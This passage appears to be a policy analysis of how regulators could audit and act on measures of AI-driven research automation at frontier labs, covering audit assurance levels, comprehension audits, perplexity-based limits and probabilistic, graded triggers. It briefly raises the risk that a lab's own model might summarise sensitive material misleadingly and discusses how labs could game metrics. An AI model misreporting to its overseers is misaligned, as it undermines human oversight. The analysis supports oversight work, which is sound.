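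Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a lab determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. This figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks, so a regulator should test it at a lab before relying on it. An error of that size would hardly obscure a cut from 66% of a lab's computing power to 20%, the example they use, but it could easily hide a small cut.

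Payroll records are useful for checking how many human workdays a lab reports. Suppose a lab reports 3,000 agent-workdays and 1,200 human workdays, a ratio of 2.5. If payroll shows that only 1,000 of the human workdays came from researchers and the rest from sales staff, the correct ratio is 3. Records of how staff use AI can confirm the number of agent-workdays, including whether the lab counted agents started by other agents.

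Interviews can reveal things that aren't in the logs, such as whether a researcher who approved an experiment had really considered any alternative. The assessor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could also run staff surveys with a standard procedure. This would stop a lab from choosing the wording or miscounting the answers, though it would not make staff better at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

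Some figures depend on judgement, such as whether AI "led" a task. For these, a second assessor should grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the first assessor's grades. If one finds that AI led 30 of 100 tasks and the other finds 42, the definition of "led" needs more work, though neither assessor has necessarily made a mistake. The regulator should publish the gap between the two results with the figure.

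### How much an audit can establish

Limited and reasonable assurance describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a figure, while Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much the auditor has had to take on trust. For example, an auditor might recount every line of code in a repository and still know little about the lab if it had chosen which repositories to show.

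AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

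The levels were designed for claims about safety and security, but the scale also suits automation figures. Because these figures describe a whole company, AAL-2 is probably the lowest useful level. According to the paper, the two highest levels are out of reach, so for now a regulator can't expect an audit to catch every well-planned deception and would still need penalties and protection for whistleblowers. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, and might benefit from more audits, which makes their admission of this limit more credible.

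An audit opinion can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them is no longer true, as in the sample entry.

### Who appoints and pays the assessors

As in the Gujarat experiment, the regulator could assign the assessors and pay them from a central fund that the labs would pay into. Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They treat other ways of paying auditors as an urgent question.

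Verification would need only a small workforce, but it may be hard to find enough people who understand frontier research and don't depend on the labs for their next job. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little over half a year of one person's work, so repeating it every quarter at five labs would take ten to eleven full-time people. A full set of measures with back-checks might need several times as many. Long waiting periods before verifiers could join a lab would protect their independence, but might also put off the researchers best able to do the work.

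Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and letting several organisations combine their expertise. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. In the first years, a regulator could use its scarce assessors for the few figures it would act on and rely on automatic recalculation for the rest.

### Full data for the regulator, a summary for the public

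Labs reasonably fear that detailed reports would help their rivals. A two-tier filing, in which the regulator receives the full data and the public receives a summary, deals with part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues would similarly give complete audit reports to boards and sometimes regulators, and shortened or redacted versions to others. Chan and colleagues consider four measures good candidates for confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in major decisions, attempts at subversion, and the two measures of computing power and spending.

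The case for secrecy is weaker for headline figures. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive, but Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed a snapshot of its own distribution. Labs could publish broad shares, such as the percentages of computing power used for research and for customers, without naming projects or giving the total.

Lifland thinks verification is essential but publication less so. That may be right if the figures are only for enforcing a limit, since an inspector can check unpublished figures. But outside experts can catch a regulator's mistakes only if they see at least the definitions, the error estimates and the trend over time.

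Confidential data could also leak from the regulator, whose staff might later join a rival lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the lab under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This would be risky if the lab's own model wrote the summaries, unless an assessor could check a sample against the originals.

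The lab could propose redactions to the public version, but the regulator should decide on them and state which conclusions depend on the redacted material. The assessor should also confirm that the summary fairly represents the full filing. If the full filing puts a lab's acceleration at 1.9 with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, a summary that says only "less than two" should fail that check.

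## Setting a trigger on an uncertain figure

Even when a figure is well defined and assessors have checked it, a regulator still has to decide what value should trigger action. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that nobody has said what value of Chan and colleagues' measures would show excessive risk. In a survey they cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers also doubted that anyone could define a good limit for it. One feared that the more concrete a limit became, the less it would relate to the actual danger.

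A trigger needs a figure to track, a threshold value for that figure, and a consequence for crossing it. These three choices depend on one another, since a harsher consequence calls for better evidence.

### Testing whether people still understand the research

Bodkin and colleagues would test people instead of setting a numerical limit. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose and study a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, then question the staff responsible, as examiners question a doctoral student. The team gets short notice and can't use AI to produce its answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why. Nobody has to explain how the resulting model works internally beyond what the field already understands.

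A team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. After a failure, the lab must pause every release, including internal ones, that depends on the team's work until the team has fixed the shortfall. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases.

A small number of random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

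This gives a regulator something definite to act on, but auditors still have to decide how much understanding is enough, and the regulator has to decide how many failures are too many. Some teams would probably have failed such a test before AI wrote any of their code. Nobody knows how many, because there is no record of a lab using the method. A pilot could help by comparing projects where AI did most of the work with projects where it did little.

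The paper's own evidence comes from public software projects that 224 organisations host on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with AI use.

Reviewers seem to be spreading similar effort over much more code, so the fall in comments per line does not necessarily mean they have become lazy. If a contributor writes 2.83 times as much code and receives 0.46 times as many comments per line, total comments rise by about 30%. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average over all changes. The thinner review matters less if AI simply uses more lines to do the same thing.

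The share of changes that received any human review held up better, staying at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. It was typically 8 percentage points lower where there were signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when every contributor counts equally. The worst results came from 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% later (about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout).

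Comments and reviews are indirect evidence of understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which tested understanding directly. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

### The perplexity proposal

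In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

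perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity results for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. He suggested that labs agree not to go below a given perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that the data would show competitors where OpenAI stood but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

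On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

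Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic worries that a limit would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite that method's alignment problems, and that labs could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

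Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have applied equally to both models.

A lab can game perplexity by making its model worse at predicting certain tokens. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A lab could do this less obviously by making its model much worse at predicting one token in a hundred. If the loss on those tokens rose by 20, the average loss would rise by 0.2 and perplexity by 22%, but the model might be just as useful.

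Perplexity also depends on how a lab splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 16. If the lab splits it into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. A regulator could prevent this by measuring loss per character on the same texts for every lab.

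Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party ruled on disputes. They expect auditors to notice the crudest tricks, and they want other limits alongside it. Like Anthropic, they worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied. If the rules then loosened or a lab broke the limit, the lab could use all those discoveries at once and improve very quickly.

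### Comparing the candidates

The table compares perplexity with three other measures a regulator might use.

| Measure | How directly it tracks risk | How a lab could game it | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | Weakly, because it misses research decisions and counts trivial code | Easily, for example by regrouping changes | Background to an inquiry |
| Acceleration of a capability index | Fairly directly for pace, but not for its cause or for human control | With some effort, through the choice of baseline, tests and models | Main trigger |
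| Human understanding | Directly for loss of oversight, but not for pace | With difficulty, if auditors are independent and give short notice | Added duty, and support for other evidence |
| Perplexity | Directly for the results of pretraining, but it misses reinforcement learning | Easily, unless auditors inspect the training and use common texts | Support for other evidence |

Acceleration comes closest to what governments worry about, but it can have causes other than automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change occurring in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. AI still wrote very little of the labs' code then. A new training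 method would therefore have nearly set off a trigger that required the rate of progress to double.

The April 2024 change also shows that the size of a speedup depends on the baseline. If progress sped up 1.9-fold then and 1.9-fold again in late 2025, it would now be 3.6 times as fast as in 2023 but only 1.9 times as fast as in early 2025. A rule should therefore measure from a fixed date and require evidence that AI is a major cause of the speedup.

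The measures have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is informative. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects. Either change alone might be harmless, but together they could be a significant concern.

### How likely is it that a lab has crossed the threshold?

A regulator should consider how uncertain an estimate is, not just whether it crosses a threshold. Otherwise, if the threshold is two, an estimate of 1.9 triggers no action, whether the true figure is almost certainly below two or has an even chance of being above it.

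METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, can serve as an example. The upper end is further from 1.9 than the lower end, so a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the right, is a reasonable choice. The calculation treats the confidence interval as a range of probable true values, which is a common shortcut:

1. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030, a distance of 0.624 before rounding.
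2. A 95% interval on a normal curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.624 / 3.92, or about 0.16.
3. With a median of 1.9, the threshold is ln(2 / 1.9) / 0.16, or 0.32 standard deviations above the middle of the curve.
4. About 37% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the chance that acceleration has passed two is about 37%.

But 1.9 is below the centre of the interval, even on a logarithmic scale, where the centre is 2.05 (the square root of 1.5 × 2.8). If the curve is centred there instead, the threshold is 0.15 standard deviations below the centre, and the chance that the lab has crossed it rises to about 56%. Two analysts using the same published numbers could therefore disagree about whether the lab had probably crossed the threshold.

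The interval also leaves out the choice of models and assumptions, which matters more. The table keeps the standard deviation at 0.16 and changes only the median.

| Median | Where it comes from | Chance of acceleration above two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative | less than 0.1% |
| 1.4 | METR's result with all developers' models | 1% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 37% |
| 2.05 | The centre of METR's interval | 56% |
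| 2.9 | METR's highest alternative | 99% |

A regulator can allow for this by giving each analysis a weight. If it gives the main estimate 70% and the result for all developers 30%, the chance is 0.7 × 37% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 26%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the regulator should ask METR or another assessor to propose them before anyone sees the lab's latest figure, and should publish them.

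### When the chance is high enough

Whether 37% is enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the lab has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of acting when it has not (a false alarm), and *M* the cost of failing to act when it has (a miss). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

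*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the chance is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Both 37% and 56% are above that, so the disagreement over the centre of the curve doesn't affect the decision. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the regulator should act above 50%, and the decision depends on which curve it uses.

A regulator deciding whether to act should weigh the extra harm from waiting until the next report, rather than the harm of the worst possible outcome. If an inquiry is already under way and the regulator will look again in three months, waiting is much less dangerous than doing nothing. People who fear a catastrophe may still argue that a miss would do so much harm that a regulator should always act. The main disagreement is probably over how dangerous a three-month wait would be. Someone who expects gradual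 progress will think the danger is low, while someone who expects a sudden jump will think it is very high.

More careful measurement cannot settle that question. Congress or another legislature should set, or at least approve, the cost ratio before the regulator knows which labs it would affect.

### A graded trigger

The rule produces a different trigger for each consequence, because a mistaken inquiry does far less harm than a mistaken restriction. A regulator could therefore use three steps instead of one. The cost ratios below are illustrative. The last column gives the estimate at which each step would begin, assuming a threshold of two and a standard deviation of 0.16.

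| Step | Assumed costs | Chance needed | Evidence needed | Estimate at which it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 10% | The lab's own figure | 1.63 |
| Added duties | A miss costs three times as much | 25% | A figure that an independent assessor has verified | 1.80 |
| Restriction | A false alarm costs three times as much | 75% | Two teams' estimates, and a measure of another kind that points the same way | 2.23 |

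In an inquiry, the regulator would ask for records and explanations. Added duties might include monthly reports, comprehension audits and notice before staff start using a new model. A restriction might delay the internal use of a new model or limit the share of computing power a lab spends on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that holding that share to 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in AI capabilities, by about a year.

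On METR's main estimate, Anthropic would have faced an inquiry and added duties but no restriction. The result is the same whether the chance is 37% or 56%, so the graded design depends less on the choice of curve than a single threshold at 50% would. A restriction would also have required a second team and another kind of evidence, such as a run of failed comprehension audits.

The Institute for Progress, whose own plan does not include automatic orders, thinks concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who expects AI progress to level off soon gives up little by accepting a restriction that applies only at a speed they think no lab will reach.

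### Burden of proof, missing data and good faith

The regulator's burden of proof should grow with the severity of the consequence. The regulator should need only the lab's figure to open an inquiry. If it wants to add duties, it should publish its calculation and let the lab use its own records to challenge it. If it wants to impose a restriction, it should have to prove its case to an independent panel within a short deadline. Once a restriction applies, the lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough for the restriction to be lifted. This matches Altman and Brockman's principle that a lab should demonstrate its safeguards before going further.

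Appeals can also become a way to delay. In Bodkin and colleagues' design, limits stay in force during an appeal, and the review board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team can't study for a second one. A regulator could likewise keep added duties in force during an appeal and judge the appeal on the records the lab had when it filed its report.

Regulators need a separate rule for missing data, because uncertainty can benefit a lab. Suppose poor records double the standard deviation to 0.32. Added duties would then begin at an estimate of 1.61 instead of 1.80, which gives a lab below the threshold a reason to keep good records. But a restriction would begin at 2.48 instead of 2.23, so a lab well above the threshold would benefit from keeping poor records.

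Bodkin and colleagues put a project on hold if its team fails to meet the auditors in time, and keep it on hold until the meeting takes place. Similarly, a regulator could open an inquiry as soon as a figure is missing, and add duties if the lab has not supplied it within a quarter. Missing data alone should not justify a restriction, since a lost log is not evidence of rapid progress. But if a lab destroyed records or refused access, the panel should be free to assume that the records were unfavourable.

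Regulators should not penalize a lab for finding and correcting its own mistake, but the lab should still meet any duty the corrected figure triggers. The same protection should cover individuals. Comprehension audits should not lead to discipline or affect performance reviews, because staff who feared for their jobs would have a strong reason to hide what they didn't know. The protection should not apply to anyone who knowingly reports a false figure.

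Every threshold should have a review date, because a fixed number can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rule covering only training runs above that number would have missed most of these models, including some of the most capable. Anthropic also expects its measures of automation, oversight and computing power to change if labs coordinate to slow down. A yearly review seems reasonable, with an earlier one after any major change in how labs train models.

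Duties should expire too. If they begin at a 25% chance, the regulator could lift them once the chance has stayed below 15% for two consecutive quarters. If they ended as soon as it fell to 24%, noise in the data could move a lab in and out of them every quarter.

### Gaming, late warning and the penalty for openness

A graded design reduces the benefit of gaming but does not prevent it. Under a single threshold, a lab could escape every consequence by lowering its estimate from 2.01 to 1.99. With three steps, a lab at 1.9 would have to get below 1.80 to avoid added duties and below 1.63 to avoid an inquiry, which would require a much larger distortion. Labs near a step have a reason to understate their figures, so the regulator should examine estimates just below each step most closely. It should also choose the projects for some comprehension audits at random, so that labs can't predict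 them.

Late warning is harder to fix. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. The graded design would have reduced the delay if the regulator had received Anthropic's private August report. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from that report, which implies a 46% chance that the true acceleration had passed two. Under the graded design, the regulator would have opened an inquiry in August and could have added duties as soon as an assessor had verified the figure.

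The design would still react only after the models had improved. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above the strongest one Anthropic had released. A regulator that waited for public releases would have missed all three. Labs should therefore include a forecast for the next model in the reports they file when staff start using a new one.

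Even so, the last steps of automation might make progress much faster within a few weeks. A short emergency pause could help, since an unnecessary pause does less harm than an unnecessary long restriction and so needs less evidence. If an unnecessary six-month restriction does three times as much harm as a miss, and an unnecessary one-month pause does a sixth as much harm as the restriction, the probability needed to justify acting falls from 75% to 33%, provided the pause prevents the same harm. It may prevent less, which would raise the probability needed.

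A trigger does punish openness if it relies on what labs choose to publish. Anthropic faced questions about its threshold partly because it had set one and given METR access. After Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity results, a former OpenAI employee thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own curve less than two weeks later. Labs would probably stop sharing such data if a voluntary chart could lead to a restriction. Voluntary figures should therefore prompt at most an inquiry, and regulators should base duties and restrictions only on reports and access they require from every frontier lab.
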